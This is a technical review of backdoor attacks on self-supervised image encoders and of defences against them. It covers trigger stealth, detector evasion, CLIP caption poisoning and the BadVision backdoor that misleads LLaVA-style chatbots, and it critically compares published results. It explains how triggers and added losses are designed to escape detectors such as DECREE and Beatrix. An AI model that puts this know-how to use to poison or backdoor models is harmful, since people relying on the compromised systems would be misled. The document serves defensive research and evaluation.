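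The table compares the published results for DeDe and DEFUSE. Chen, Gui and colleagues report precision, the share of flagged inputs that had triggers. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from that precision, assuming half the test images had triggers, as the paper's other results suggest.

| Attack | DeDe, triggered inputs flagged | DeDe, clean inputs flagged | DEFUSE, triggered inputs flagged | DEFUSE, clean inputs flagged |
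|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 93.1% | 6.9% | 93.4% | 17% |
| DRUPE | 97.6% | 2.4% | 80.2% | 14% |
| CTRL | 87.2% | 12.8% | 75.5% | 23% |
| BLTO | not tested | not tested | 86.8% | 20% |
| Saha and colleagues' patch | not tested | not tested | 85.2% | 20% |

DeDe seems better here, but its tests used 32 × 32 images and DEFUSE's used 224 × 224. When Chen, Gui and colleagues ran DeDe on their larger images, it did no better than guessing on CTRL and BLTO. They attribute this to the image size, but that can't be the whole reason, because Hou and colleagues used DeDe to detect a patch attack on an image-text encoder perfectly with images just as large. The Platonic Defense paper, which has the same first author as *DEFUSE*, reports an average AUC of 0.78 for DeDe. The published results don't settle how well DeDe works on ordinary photographs.

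DEFUSE's false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. If a service received 10,000 images and 100 carried CTRL's trigger, DEFUSE would flag about 76 of the triggered images and 2,200 of the clean ones at the rates above. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more triggers. In a test with 1% triggered images, where each detector could discard at most 10% of the data, DEFUSE found only 44% of the images with Saha and colleagues' patch and 39% of those with BadEncoder's.

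In that test, Chen, Gui and colleagues then trained a classifier to recognise triggered images, using the images DEFUSE had flagged and 10,000 clean ones. This raised both detection rates above 99%. They report this only for attacks other than CTRL and BLTO, and the user would first need to collect a large batch of suspect inputs.

### The Platonic Defense: do other encoders agree?

The Platonic Defense checks the suspect encoder against trusted ones. It takes its name from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that large models become more alike as they improve, even if their architectures and training tasks differ, because they all learn about the same world.

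Two good encoders should agree about which images are similar, even though their vectors for the same image differ and may not have the same length. Chen, Dong and colleagues measured how far encoders agree on each image's nearest neighbours and found substantial agreement among those trained to recognise images. Untrained networks scored almost zero. If independently trained encoders usually agree, a strong disagreement about one image suggests that somebody has tampered with one of them.

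To measure disagreement, the user sends each image through the suspect encoder and two reference encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP2. A transformer, a network that lets the three vectors influence one another, turns them into new vectors of equal length. The score, called the energy, is low when the vectors fit together:

$$-E = \alpha\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(h_s,\,h_k)+\beta$$

Here *h*ₛ is the new vector for the suspect encoder, *h*ₖ is the one for reference *k*, and *K* is the number of references. Training sets the constants *α* and *β*.

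The transformer learns to give mismatched examples higher energy than matching ones. In a matching example, all three vectors come from the same image. In a mismatched one, the suspect encoder's vector comes from a different image, so the reference vectors might represent a frog and the suspect encoder's vector a truck. An image of a frog with the trigger added should look much like a mismatched example, so training needs only clean images and no example of the trigger.

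Chen, Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how well this can work. For the best possible energy *E*\*,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[E^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[E^*] \;\geq\; I(Z_s;\,Z_r)$$

The right-hand side is the mutual information between the suspect encoder's vectors *Z*ₛ and the references' vectors *Z*ᵣ, which measures how much you can learn about one from the other. If the encoders have learned similar things about images, the mutual information is large, and so is the gap in energy.

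The proof assumes that a triggered image behaves like a random mismatch. That is reasonable for a white square, which trusted encoders mostly ignore, but less safe for a trigger like BLTO's, which also misled clean encoders on CIFAR-10. If the trusted encoders also mistake the frog for a truck, all the encoders agree and the energy stays low.

### Repairing features as well as flagging them

The Platonic Defense can also repair a suspect vector. Chen, Dong and colleagues train a second version of the network to remove noise from the suspect encoder's clean vectors, using the references as a guide. When an image arrives, this network takes 20 steps to generate a vector that fits the references, and the user's classifier receives that vector.

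They tested the defence on an ImageNet encoder with seven attacks, including CTRL, BLTO, BadEncoder and DRUPE:

| Measure | No defence | Platonic Defense |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, average of seven attacks | 99.2% | 3.4% |
| Triggered images classified correctly, average | 0.6% | 66.5% |
| ASR, CTRL | 99.96% | 2.0% |
| ASR, BLTO | 94.4% | 3.3% |
| ASR, Noisy Alignment | 100% | 18.2% |

These are the best published repair results for imperceptible triggers in this setting. Accuracy on clean images was 77.5%, slightly higher than without the defence, probably because the reference encoders are stronger than the one under test.

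The attacks in this test were unusually strong. CTRL's ASR was nearly 100%, compared with 49–67% in Zhu and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-100 and chance level in some other tests. The attacker in this paper controls the encoder's training, so the results may not apply to the weaker backdoors that a poisoner usually achieves.

The method is less impressive as a detector. Its average AUC was 0.94, compared with 0.97 for Beatrix and 0.99 for Decomp, a defence from 2025. It scored 0.84 on BLTO. The trigger's effect on the references could explain the low score, but the method scored the same on BadEncoder, whose trigger is a white square. The paper gives no false-alarm rates.

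A user who trusts DINOv2 and SigLIP2 could build the classifier on one of them instead. The defence is most useful when the suspect encoder has learned something that the public ones haven't, perhaps from medical scans. But the references may represent such images less well, which weakens the assumption of agreement. Chen, Dong and colleagues tested the defence on ordinary photographs, on which the references work best.

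### Removing the backdoor from the weights

Repairing each vector leaves the backdoor in the encoder. The simplest way to remove it is distillation on clean images, described earlier. In Saha and colleagues' test, distillation cut false positives from 1,683 to 38, but it also lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, even with a quarter of the original training set as clean data.

Unlike distillation, which doesn't require the user to find the trigger, SSL-Cleanse uses the pattern that its scan has recovered. It makes two views of a clean image and adds the pattern to one of them half the time. It then trains a copy of the encoder to give that view the features that the original encoder gives the other view. This teaches the copy to ignore a trigger that the original has learned. A similar arrangement kept the encoder from learning a trigger in Saha and colleagues' one-view test.

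The removal worked well against both attacks that Zheng and colleagues tested:

| Dataset | Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Saha and colleagues' patch | 38–48% | 0.6–1.1% | 0.9–1.4 points |
| CIFAR-10 | CTRL | 60–82% | 1.2–2.0% | 0.6–1.4 points |
| ImageNet-100 | Saha and colleagues' patch | 32–35% | 0.1–0.6% | 0.3–1.6 points |
| ImageNet-100 | CTRL | 36–45% | 0.2–0.4% | 0.7–1.9 points |

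The method reduces accuracy far less than distillation does, but a user can only remove a trigger that the scan has found, and the scan missed a quarter of the backdoored encoders. The scan looks for one fixed pattern per cluster, so it's unclear how well the method would work on BLTO or INACTIVE, whose triggers vary from image to image.

Two later methods are MIMIC, which uses mutual information to choose what a distilled encoder should copy, and Mudjacking, which patches an encoder's weights. Chen, Dong and colleagues mention both but don't compare them with their own defence.

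Chen, Gui and colleagues tried cleaning the input instead. They added some noise to each image and used DEFUSE's generator to redraw it. On an image-text encoder with a patch backdoor, this cut the ASR from 95.2% to 8.0%, but only 22% of the triggered images then got the right label, and most of the others got a wrong label that the attacker hadn't chosen.

### What the user needs

None of the five methods below needs labels or the original training data, but their other requirements differ widely.

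| Method | Clean images | Other networks and computing |
|---|---|---|
| DECREE | 1,000; 50 gave a similar result | none; 15–20 seconds for a small encoder |
| SSL-Cleanse | about 12,700 for ImageNet-100 | none; 20 minutes to scan and 7 to remove a backdoor, on two graphics cards |
| DeDe | a public set such as CIFAR-10 or STL-10 | a small decoder, trained for each suspect encoder |
| DEFUSE | 900 classes of ImageNet, roughly a million images | Stable Diffusion XL, fine-tuned for each suspect encoder, and DINOv2; 20–30 generation steps per input |
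| Platonic Defense | part of ImageNet | two trusted encoders and a 12-layer transformer; 20 steps per repaired vector |

The training images don't all have to be clean. Hou and colleagues allow up to 1% of DeDe's training images to carry the trigger. DEFUSE still worked when 30,000 of its training images, about 3.3%, carried the trigger. Chen, Gui and colleagues suspect that the generator has already learned so much about real pictures that a few bad examples can't train it to draw a frog from a truck's features.

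DEFUSE's generator also didn't need to be trained on the same kind of pictures as the user's. After training on ImageNet, it detected 87% of triggered chest X-rays with 17% false alarms, and 80% of triggered aerial photographs with 2% false alarms.

Most users can run DECREE on every encoder they download because it takes little compute, but it misses nearly all triggers that people can't see. DEFUSE and the Platonic Defense handle those triggers better but take far more compute, because they add processing to every input for as long as the encoder is in use.

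### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that catches existing attacks may fail once an attacker plans for it. Feng and colleagues tested this on DECREE by adding to BadEncoder a loss that pushes triggered images apart. The table shows averages over ten encoders per setting.

| Weight of the added loss | DECREE's score (alarm below 0.1) | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.056 | 99.7% | 76.2% |
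| 0.5 | 0.084 | 93.6% | 73.0% |
| 1 | 0.140 | 69.9% | 72.5% |
| 2 | 0.276 | 31.0% | 72.1% |

The DECREE paper concluded that an attacker can't easily evade its detector and keep a high attack success rate. DRUPE later did both by giving the triggered images many different targets instead of just pushing them apart. The main experiments for SSL-Cleanse and DeDe don't include an attacker who knows the defence, so their detection rates may also fall against one who does.

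To test DEFUSE, Chen, Gui and colleagues let the attacker alter each triggered image by up to 16 brightness levels to make the redrawn picture match the original. This lowered the AUC to 0.78 on 50 images, and adding random noise to the inputs raised it to 0.90. But this attacker could change only the images. They didn't test an attacker who controls training and could also adapt the encoder to the defence, as in DRUPE.

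To attack the Platonic Defense, an adversary has to make the reference encoders agree with the backdoored one. Chen, Dong and colleagues simulated this with four references. With all four intact, the attack success rate was 0%. Corrupting DINOv2 alone left it at 0%, but corrupting SigLIP2 alone raised it to 25.7%, and corrupting both raised it to 70.3%. The paper's main tests use only these two references.

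In that simulation, accuracy on clean images also fell to 4.3%, so any user would have noticed the problem. A more careful attacker would leave the references unchanged and look for a trigger that misleads them too. Both references are public, so the attacker can test candidate triggers against them as often as needed.

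## How well do imperceptible triggers escape people and defences?

Papers that introduce an imperceptible trigger usually compare triggered images with the originals and test the attack against existing defences. The trigger's designers choose both the comparisons and the defences. There is reasonable evidence that people miss INACTIVE's trigger. The evidence that defences miss INACTIVE, BLTO and DSBA is weaker than the papers suggest.

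### Can people see the triggers?

Of the three groups, only Zhang and colleagues, who designed INACTIVE, tested whether people could spot the triggers. They picked 50 ImageNet photographs at random and made a triggered copy of each with every attack. For each attack, five participants looked at the 50 originals and the 50 copies in random order and judged whether each image had a trigger. The researchers had briefed them beforehand on triggers and on the attacks used for comparison.

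The fooling rate is the share of wrong answers. Someone who can't see the trigger and has to guess will be wrong about half the time, so an attacker can't expect a rate much above 50%. INACTIVE's rate was 49.5%, compared with 29.2% for CTRL and 4.9% for Saha and colleagues' patch.

CTRL's trigger was far from invisible. Participants flagged 69% of the triggered images, although they also flagged 27% of the clean ones. They knew what triggers were and were looking for them, so people who weren't looking would probably miss more. Inspection by eye is a poor way to find even CTRL's poison, because a reviewer with the same accuracy who checked 10,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, would flag 69 of the poisoned images and about 2,700 clean ones.

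The briefing may explain part of INACTIVE's lead. If it covered only the attacks used for comparison, participants knew what to look for in every set except INACTIVE's. But each set contained both the original and the triggered copy of every photograph, which should have made any trigger easier to find. With 500 answers per attack, chance is unlikely to explain the 20-point gap between INACTIVE and CTRL, but five participants are too few to show how much viewers differ. The results also contain small errors. For example, the reported miss rate of 50.6% for INACTIVE's triggered images would be 126.5 of 250 answers, which is not a whole number.

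Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people can still detect subtle artefacts such as slight colour changes, and they print triggered photographs beside the originals to show this. Colour changes fit the attack's design, which trains the trigger to differ in colour from augmented images. "Imperceptible" here means that people couldn't pick out the triggered images in a mixed set, though they may still notice a difference when an image is beside its original.

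### Similarity scores and human judgement

The BLTO paper limits how much each pixel can change and shows a sample image, while the DSBA paper relies on similarity scores. The table compares such scores, which Zhang and colleagues measured on 32 × 32 images, with the fooling rates from the ImageNet photographs.

| Trigger | Fooling rate | SSIM (higher is more similar) | PSNR (higher is more similar) | LPIPS (lower is more similar) |
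|---|---|---|---|---|
| INACTIVE | 49.5% | 0.963 | 35.9 dB | 0.0090 |
| CTRL | 29.2% | 0.903 | 32.4 dB | 0.0003 |
| BLTO | 25.0% | 0.842 | 29.7 dB | 0.0094 |
| Kelvin filter | 11.6% | 0.496 | 16.2 dB | 0.1400 |
| BadEncoder's patch | 6.4% | 0.836 | 14.1 dB | 0.0769 |
| Saha and colleagues' patch | 4.9% | 0.874 | 16.2 dB | 0.0964 |

INACTIVE is harder to see than CTRL as measured by SSIM and PSNR, but CTRL has the better LPIPS, about 26 times lower. Participants found INACTIVE harder to spot, even though LPIPS is the score meant to follow human judgement most closely.

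SSIM isn't reliable either. Saha and colleagues' patch has a better SSIM than BLTO's trigger, but people were wrong five times as often about BLTO. The Kelvin filter has a much worse SSIM than either patch and still fooled people more often. The scores measure how much an image has changed, while people may judge mainly whether it looks odd. A filter changes every pixel but leaves a normal-looking photograph, whereas a patch looks out of place even though it changes few pixels.

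The distortion a trigger causes can also vary widely around its average. INACTIVE's PSNR ranged from 24.1 to 46.6 dB across six pairs of training set and downstream task. At the low end, with an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 as the downstream task, its average squared pixel change was nearly seven times CTRL's. With four other training methods, INACTIVE's PSNR averaged 28.4 dB, below CTRL's 32.4 dB.

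The published scores don't support *DSBA*'s claim that its trigger is harder to see than INACTIVE's. The paper presents its trigger as stealthier on five similarity scores, with a PSNR of 36.8 dB against 35.7 dB. But the paper also gives 36.8 dB for a single pair of datasets in its ablation tests, and its detailed results average 33.2 dB over nine pairs. On the six pairs that both papers tested, DSBA also averages 33.2 dB, while INACTIVE averages 41.1 dB in its own paper. The two attacks' SSIM values on those pairs are almost equal.

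### The defence tests

The table combines the designers' own tests from the three papers. Ranges cover several encoders.

| Defence and measure | INACTIVE | BLTO | DSBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE, score (alarm below 0.1) | 0.15–0.39 | 0.20 and 0.23 | above 0.1 |
| Neural Cleanse, anomaly index (alarm above 2) | 0.88–1.61 | 1.34 | below 2 |
| SSL-Cleanse, anomaly index (alarm above 2) | not tested | 1.56 | not tested |
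| Beatrix, triggered inputs found | 0 of 500 (CIFAR-10); 5 of 500 (STL-10) | not tested | 4 of 497 (STL-10) |
| ASSET, poisoned images found | 7.14% | 5.39% | not tested |
| ASSET, clean images flagged | 1.8% | 32.17% | not tested |

STRIP and Grad-CAM also failed to expose INACTIVE or DSBA, according to the attacks' designers. With STRIP, the entropies of clean and triggered inputs overlapped. Zhang and colleagues think that STRIP destroys INACTIVE's trigger when it blends in another picture, so the model responds to triggered inputs as it does to clean ones. The Grad-CAM heatmaps looked similar for clean and backdoored models. Both papers show these results as plots or sample images and give no detection rates.

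### Defences that expect a patch

Feng and colleagues built DECREE to detect patch triggers, and it had already missed CTRL in their own tests. To check whether its score can reveal BLTO, Sun and colleagues scanned clean encoders as well as backdoored ones. With SimCLR, the clean encoder scored 0.19 and the backdoored one 0.23. With BYOL, both scored 0.20. A backdoored encoder should score lower than a clean one, so no threshold would have usefully separated them. The INACTIVE results include no clean encoders, so a reader can't tell whether the lowest score there, 0.15, is unusual.

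However, DECREE isn't always worse on faint triggers. Chen, Gui and colleagues, who designed DEFUSE, used DECREE to sort individual 224 × 224 images. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is about 0.5 for guessing when half the inputs have triggers. DECREE scored 0.72 on BLTO, 0.60 on CTRL and only 0.48 on BadEncoder's patch, the kind of trigger it was built to find. They used DECREE differently from its designers, which may explain the low score on the patch.

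Neural Cleanse searches for one pattern that works on every image, but the triggers of INACTIVE, BLTO and DSBA vary between images. Neural Cleanse is also a weak test of stealth on encoders. In Li and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, even a visible patch passed under contrastive training, with an index of only 1.09, so a trigger that passes may be no better hidden than the patch.

Grad-CAM is most useful when a small region drives the prediction, which isn't the case for a trigger spread over the whole image. DECREE, Neural Cleanse, STRIP and Grad-CAM have nevertheless become a common set of tests. *IPBA* (2025) uses the same four to test its imperceptible attack on federated self-supervised learning, in which several parties train one model without pooling their data.

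SSL-Cleanse searches for faint changes over the whole image, and it missed BLTO when Sun and colleagues tested it. But they had to write their own version because no public code was available, and they report a single index. SSL-Cleanse also missed a quarter of backdoored encoders in its designers' tests, so one miss isn't strong evidence that BLTO evades it.

### Beatrix gives stronger evidence

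The Beatrix tests are more convincing because they include an attack that Beatrix is known to catch, which shows that the detector was working. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, Beatrix flagged 499 of 500 triggered inputs for BadEncoder and none for INACTIVE. It also flagged 24 of 500 clean inputs, a false-positive rate that was the same for both attacks.

Zhang and colleagues say that DECREE, Beatrix and ASSET mainly rely on visible characteristics of triggers. This is wrong for Beatrix, which examines features. In tests by DRUPE's designers, DRUPE evaded Beatrix with a visible patch, so a trigger does not need to be invisible to evade Beatrix, and invisibility alone may not be enough. INACTIVE more likely escapes because its triggered images have ordinary-looking features.

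Triggered inputs may even look too ordinary. Beatrix flagged none of 500, but would have flagged about 24 if it had flagged them at the same rate as clean inputs. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, so triggered inputs must have been less likely than clean ones to deviate strongly by Beatrix's measure. The DSBA result has the same pattern, with 4 triggered and 22 clean inputs flagged. A detector that also looked for unusually typical features might find some triggered inputs, although nobody seems to have tried this.

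### ASSET under the wrong conditions

ASSET filters a training set, but INACTIVE's victim receives a trained encoder and no poisoned training set. To run ASSET, Zhang and colleagues added their trigger to CIFAR-10 and trained an encoder on the modified dataset.

They describe this dataset as 100% poisoned. If every image carried the trigger, the test broke ASSET's assumption that at most half the data is poisoned, and there were no clean images from which to calculate the reported false-positive rate of 1.8%. If they poisoned only the target class, but all of it, about 10% of the images carried the trigger, and both the false-positive rate and ASSET's 7.14% detection rate make sense. Either way, a user can't tell from that detection rate whether a downloaded INACTIVE encoder is safe.

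ASSET suits BLTO better because BLTO does poison training data. Sun and colleagues used 501 poisoned images, about 1% of CIFAR-10. ASSET detected 27 of them (5.39%) and wrongly flagged about 15,900 clean images. Flagging the same number of images at random would have caught about 160 poisoned ones.

This could mean that ASSET's detector scored BLTO's poison as cleaner than the clean images, or that the detector didn't train properly. In its designers' tests, ASSET found nearly all of CTRL's poison at the same poisoning rate while removing few clean images. Running the same code on CTRL would have helped to tell which explanation is right, but the paper doesn't report doing so.

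### Noise and the adaptive test

Zhang and colleagues also damaged test images with JPEG compression and two kinds of random noise. INACTIVE's ASR stayed high in most cases. Under Poisson noise, which imitates random variation in a camera's sensor, it remained close to 100%. Without the requirement that triggered images differ from augmented ones, it ranged from 12% to 61%. This suggests the requirement helps, but ordinary image noise isn't a defence designed to remove this trigger.

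An adaptive test of INACTIVE, run on an encoder trained with CIFAR-10, is meant to represent a defender who knows how the attack works. Because INACTIVE separates triggered images from augmented ones by colour, this defender adds noise to hue, saturation and brightness, both when training the classifier and when using it.

| Downstream task | ASR, no defence | ASR, salt-and-pepper noise | ASR, Poisson noise |
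|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |
| STL-10 | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| SVHN | 98.8% | 95.3% | 91.1% |

The noise barely helped, but a defender who knew about the colour differences could do more. For example, converting every input to grey would remove hue and saturation, and contrastive encoders already learn to tolerate that change. The conversion might not stop INACTIVE, which can also alter brightness, but it is an obvious test. A defender with clean images could also fine-tune the encoder, which greatly weakened BadEncoder and DRUPE.

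### What survives when BLTO's victim cleans up

Sun and colleagues also tried to remove BLTO's effect from a CIFAR-10 encoder:

| Defence | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 91.0% |
| Channel Lipschitzness-based pruning | 87.6% | 85.1% |
| I-BAU, a form of adversarial training | 56.9% | 80.3% |
| Distillation on the clean CIFAR-10 training set | 81.1% | 89.5% |

Of the many pruning settings tested, most that kept reasonable accuracy left the attack success rate (ASR) high. So a poor choice of setting doesn't explain why pruning failed.

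Distillation reduced patch attacks to about 1% but was less effective against BLTO. BLTO's trigger also works on clean CIFAR-10 encoders, so distillation may have removed the backdoor and left the trigger's ordinary adversarial effect. I-BAU's larger reduction fits this explanation, since adversarial training makes models harder to mislead with small changes. Measuring how much of the backdoor survived would require testing the same trigger on an encoder that had never trained on poisoned data.

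### What other defences would change

BLTO does worse against defences that don't assume a patch. In tests by Chen, Gui and colleagues at 224 × 224 pixels, DEFUSE scored 0.88 on BLTO and 0.84 on CTRL by the precision-recall measure. The Platonic Defense of Chen, Dong and colleagues reduced both attacks' success rates to 2–3%. BLTO's success against DECREE and Neural Cleanse is therefore mostly evidence of those two defences' limits.

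Nobody appears to have published tests of these newer defences on INACTIVE or DSBA. The defences would probably do better than DECREE, because under both attacks the features of triggered images still don't match what the images show. DeDe, the detector by Hou and colleagues, is less certain to help because it failed on BLTO in the DEFUSE tests.

The Beatrix results would stand, because Beatrix already doesn't assume that the trigger is a patch. They are the best evidence that INACTIVE and DSBA can evade a defence suited to detecting them, although only the attacks' designers have run these tests.

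### What a fair test needs

A fair test would evaluate an attack and the defence against it under the same threat model. For BLTO, the defender should be someone who trains on the poisoned data and may filter it first. For INACTIVE and DSBA, the defender should have only the finished encoder. The ASSET results for INACTIVE and BLTO would then not be presented as directly comparable.

**The false-positive rate** should also be fixed in advance, using only clean data. ASSET's detection rates for INACTIVE and BLTO differ by less than two points, but one run flagged 1.8% of clean images and the other 32.17%. Setting both false-positive rates to 1%, for instance, would make the detection rates comparable. Each test should include a clean encoder and an attack the defence is known to catch, to check whether the defence is working.

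The test should give human participants and defences the same full-size triggered images, with the trigger at the same strength. Zhang and colleagues' human study used ImageNet photographs, but their defence tests used encoders for 32 × 32 images. A trigger could therefore escape people at one size and defences at the other without escaping both at either size. For CTRL, the test should include the stronger trigger that its designers recommend for activating the backdoor.

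Finally, the attacker and defender in a test should each know the other's method. In INACTIVE's adaptive test the defender knows something about the attack, while in the tests of DEFUSE and the Platonic Defense the attacker knows something about the defence. In none of them can both sides respond. A defender could train a detector on examples from the attacker's trigger generator, and the attacker could then retrain the generator and the encoder against that detector. Repeating this would take far more work than running a published defence once, but it would show whether a trigger stays hidden after a defender has tried to find it.

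## Do the findings hold for masked, image-text and other encoders?

Faint triggers may fail on contrastive encoders because heavy augmentation damages them or teaches the encoder to ignore similar changes. If so, these triggers should work better on encoders trained with little augmentation or without matching two views of an image. Results for image-text encoders give some indirect support for this prediction, though the use of captions could also explain them. Results for masked encoders barely test the prediction.

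### Masked autoencoders

To train a masked autoencoder (MAE), a program divides each image into small squares and hides a random 75% of them. The encoder turns the visible squares into features, and a second network predicts the hidden pixels from these features. Training needs only one view of each image, and the only augmentations are usually cropping and mirroring.

Saha and colleagues included MAE in their ten experiments with a visible patch. Poisoning raised the average number of false positives from 13 to 82, an ASR of about 1.7%, compared with 9% for MoCo v2 and 29% for BYOL. The patch lowered accuracy from about 64% to 55% in both clean and poisoned encoders, so poisoning doesn't seem to have made MAE more sensitive to the patch.

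Saha and colleagues suggest that MAE may resist the attack because it doesn't pull two views of an image together. But they also fine-tuned the whole MAE network on labelled images, because it did badly as a frozen encoder with few labels. This fine-tuning may have erased a backdoor, as it largely did with BadEncoder.

### One patch or nine

In *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling*, Shen, He and colleagues (2022) kept their encoders frozen, which rules out fine-tuning as the cause. They repeated the attack on MAE and CAE, a method that hides half of each image and predicts a coded summary of the hidden squares. They also tried pasting nine copies of the patch on each image. The table gives ASRs for encoders trained on 20 ImageNet classes.

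| Encoder | Patches per image | CIFAR-10, clean encoder | CIFAR-10, poisoned encoder | STL-10, clean encoder | STL-10, poisoned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 1 | 50.2% | 53.0% | 15.1% | 28.9% |
| MAE | 9 | 57.0% | 98.9% | 17.5% | 97.7% |
| CAE | 1 | 28.3% | 26.6% | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| CAE | 9 | 34.5% | 52.0% | 12.5% | 15.7% |

One patch had little effect even with a frozen encoder, so MAE's resistance doesn't depend on fine-tuning. Nine patches worked almost every time on MAE, but that attack used a poisoning rate of 4.5%, nine times Saha and colleagues' rate, and nine coloured squares are easy to see.

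Shen and colleagues think a single patch fails because masking often hides it, but this can't be the whole reason, since CAE hides less of the image than MAE and yet resists the attack better. Masking also rarely hides all of a large patch. Saha and colleagues' patch was 50 pixels wide, so it touched at least 16 of the 196 squares in an image, and random masking hides all 16 only about 1% of the time. Perhaps nine copies work because the encoder can use a visible copy to fill in the hidden ones, so training would favor learning the pattern.

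The attack success rate also depends heavily on the pattern. With nine white squares, it was only 7.2% on STL-10, lower than for a clean encoder. With another pattern, it was 62.7% on STL-10 but 0% on CIFAR-10, where the clean encoder's rate was 57.6%.

An attacker who controls training does much better. Shen and colleagues used BadEncoder's method to add a backdoor to a published MAE encoder, and reached an ASR of 96.5% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on STL-10. They had to switch masking off during the attack, because with it on, the ASR fell to 27.2% and 0% respectively, and the encoder lost almost half of its accuracy.

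All of these triggers were visible. Shen and colleagues left hidden triggers for later work, so their results don't show whether a faint trigger does better under masked training. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, achieved an ASR of 98–99% with a faint trigger on a masked encoder called EVA. But their attacker controls training, and optimised triggers also succeed on contrastive encoders under those conditions. EVA also doesn't test masking alone, because it learns to predict another encoder's features for the masked squares.

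A poisoner's faint trigger may or may not work on MAE. MAE isn't trained to ignore colour changes, which should help the attacker. But it also isn't trained to match two views of an image, so training does less to link the trigger to trucks.

DINO, another widely used method, is a poor test of the prediction because it closely resembles BYOL and also uses heavy augmentation. Faint triggers should work poorly on it for the same reasons.

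### Captions take the place of labels

CLIP, OpenAI's image-text model, has one encoder for images and one for text. Its contrastive loss gives each image and its caption similar vectors and pushes mismatched pairs apart. OpenAI trained it on 400 million pairs with random cropping as the only image augmentation. Users can classify a picture without training a classifier, which is called zero-shot classification, by checking whether its vector is closer to the vector for "a photo of a truck" or "a photo of a frog".

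Captions restore much of the control an attacker loses when data has no labels, because the attacker can pair a picture of a frog with a caption about trucks. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, showed that this requires little poison. They collected real captions that contained the target word and attached them to the poisoned pictures. The captions had to vary, because if they were all the same, the model could reduce the loss by changing how it represents that caption and leave the image encoder unchanged.

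In a dataset of 3 million image-text pairs, three poisoned pairs were enough to make the model mislabel one chosen image in 40% of attempts. A backdoor attack that added a small checkerboard to 300 images, or 0.01% of the data, reached an ASR of about 50% in zero-shot classification. Saha and colleagues had poisoned a share of their data fifty times as large and got a much lower ASR.

The checkerboard was always in the upper left corner, where a patch fails in ordinary contrastive learning. In CLIP, only one crop has to contain the patch, because the crop is paired with a caption, which cropping doesn't affect.

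These results may not apply when CLIP is used as an ordinary encoder. Carlini and Terzis found that zero-shot classification could be vulnerable to the backdoor even when a classifier trained on the image features was not. They didn't explain why.

Captions also limit an attacker who buys expired domains, because the attacker can change only the pictures. The attacker would have to find image addresses whose captions already mention trucks, then serve triggered pictures of other things from them. This is feasible but leaves fewer addresses to choose from.

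### Do faint triggers work on CLIP?

WaNet's warp had no effect in BadEncoder, but it appears to work on CLIP. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses it as the invisible attack in its tests on CLIP, which would make little sense if the warp did nothing there. This evidence is indirect and doesn't show how often the warp succeeds.

If faint triggers do work on CLIP, the reason may be its weak augmentation or its captions. False captions act much like the false labels that make these triggers succeed in supervised learning. The usual test set-up, from *CleanCLIP* (2023), replaces the captions of 1,500 images in a set of 3 million with a caption for the target class. Separating the two causes would require training two CLIP models on the same poisoned pairs, one with crops only and one with SimCLR's colour changes and blur.

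*BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) disguises its trigger as a small QR code, which people are used to seeing on posters and packaging. It also inserts a phrase about the target into the original caption instead of replacing the caption, so that the pair still looks plausible. With 0.3% of the data poisoned, the ASR was 99.99%, and it stayed above 99.9% under nineteen defences. However, parts of the method shape the model's weights directly so that later fine-tuning can't remove the backdoor, which an attacker who only releases poisoned pairs can't do.

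### What a backdoored encoder does to a chatbot's answers

Vision-language models such as LLaVA answer questions about pictures. Their developers often take a published image encoder, freeze it and connect it to a language model, so any backdoor in the encoder carries over to the combined model. Liu and Zhang's BadVision attack exploits this by making the encoder represent every triggered picture as if it were one chosen target picture.

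The attacker starts from a clean encoder and searches for a single noise pattern, with changes of at most 8 out of 255 levels, that moves any picture's features towards the target's. The attacker then fine-tunes the encoder so that pictures with the noise match the target's features and clean pictures keep their original ones. The encoder needs only small changes because the noise has already brought the features closer to the target's.

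An extra loss hides the backdoor from detectors such as DECREE, which search for a pattern that makes many pictures' features alike:

$$L_f = -\,\mathbb{E}\; s\big(f'(x+\delta),\, f(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here *f* is the clean encoder, *f′* is the backdoored one, *s* is cosine similarity, and *x* is a picture. During training, the attacker repeatedly searches in a similar way for a decoy pattern *δ* that differs from the real trigger. The loss is low when the backdoored encoder responds to the decoy as the clean encoder does. After this training, the backdoored CLIP encoder scored 0.22 on DECREE and the EVA encoder scored 0.50, both well above the 0.1 threshold below which DECREE flags an encoder.

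Liu and Zhang counted an attack as successful if the model's caption mentioned the main subject of the target picture. The ranges cover five sets of test pictures.

| Attack | LLaVA with CLIP | MiniGPT-4 with EVA |
|---|---|---|
| Faint noise on a clean encoder | 10–53% | 0–3% |
| BadEncoder with a white square | 0–4% | 99–100% |
| BadVision | 100% | 98–99% |

The first row is the kind of control that the INACTIVE and DSBA papers lack. It shows that noise alone can sometimes fool LLaVA, but that most of BadVision's success comes from the backdoor.

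BadEncoder reported an ASR of at least 98.9% on a CLIP encoder, but it tested only simple classifiers. The attack failed when Liu and Zhang tested it on a larger version of CLIP with LLaVA, which uses a far more detailed set of features that can contain over 40,000 numbers. It damaged the encoder so badly that LLaVA gave poor answers even about clean pictures.

With BadVision's trigger, LLaVA described a bus at a stop as a museum painting of a smiling woman, because the target picture was the *Mona Lisa*. Across eight benchmarks, the trigger reduced the model's scores by an average of 77.6% relative to normal. The model still answered 54% of yes-or-no questions correctly, about the same as guessing, but only 14.7% of open-ended ones. Without the trigger, scores fell by an average of 1.4 points. The attack also worked when the same encoder was used in a larger LLaVA model without further training,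 with an attack success rate of 100%.

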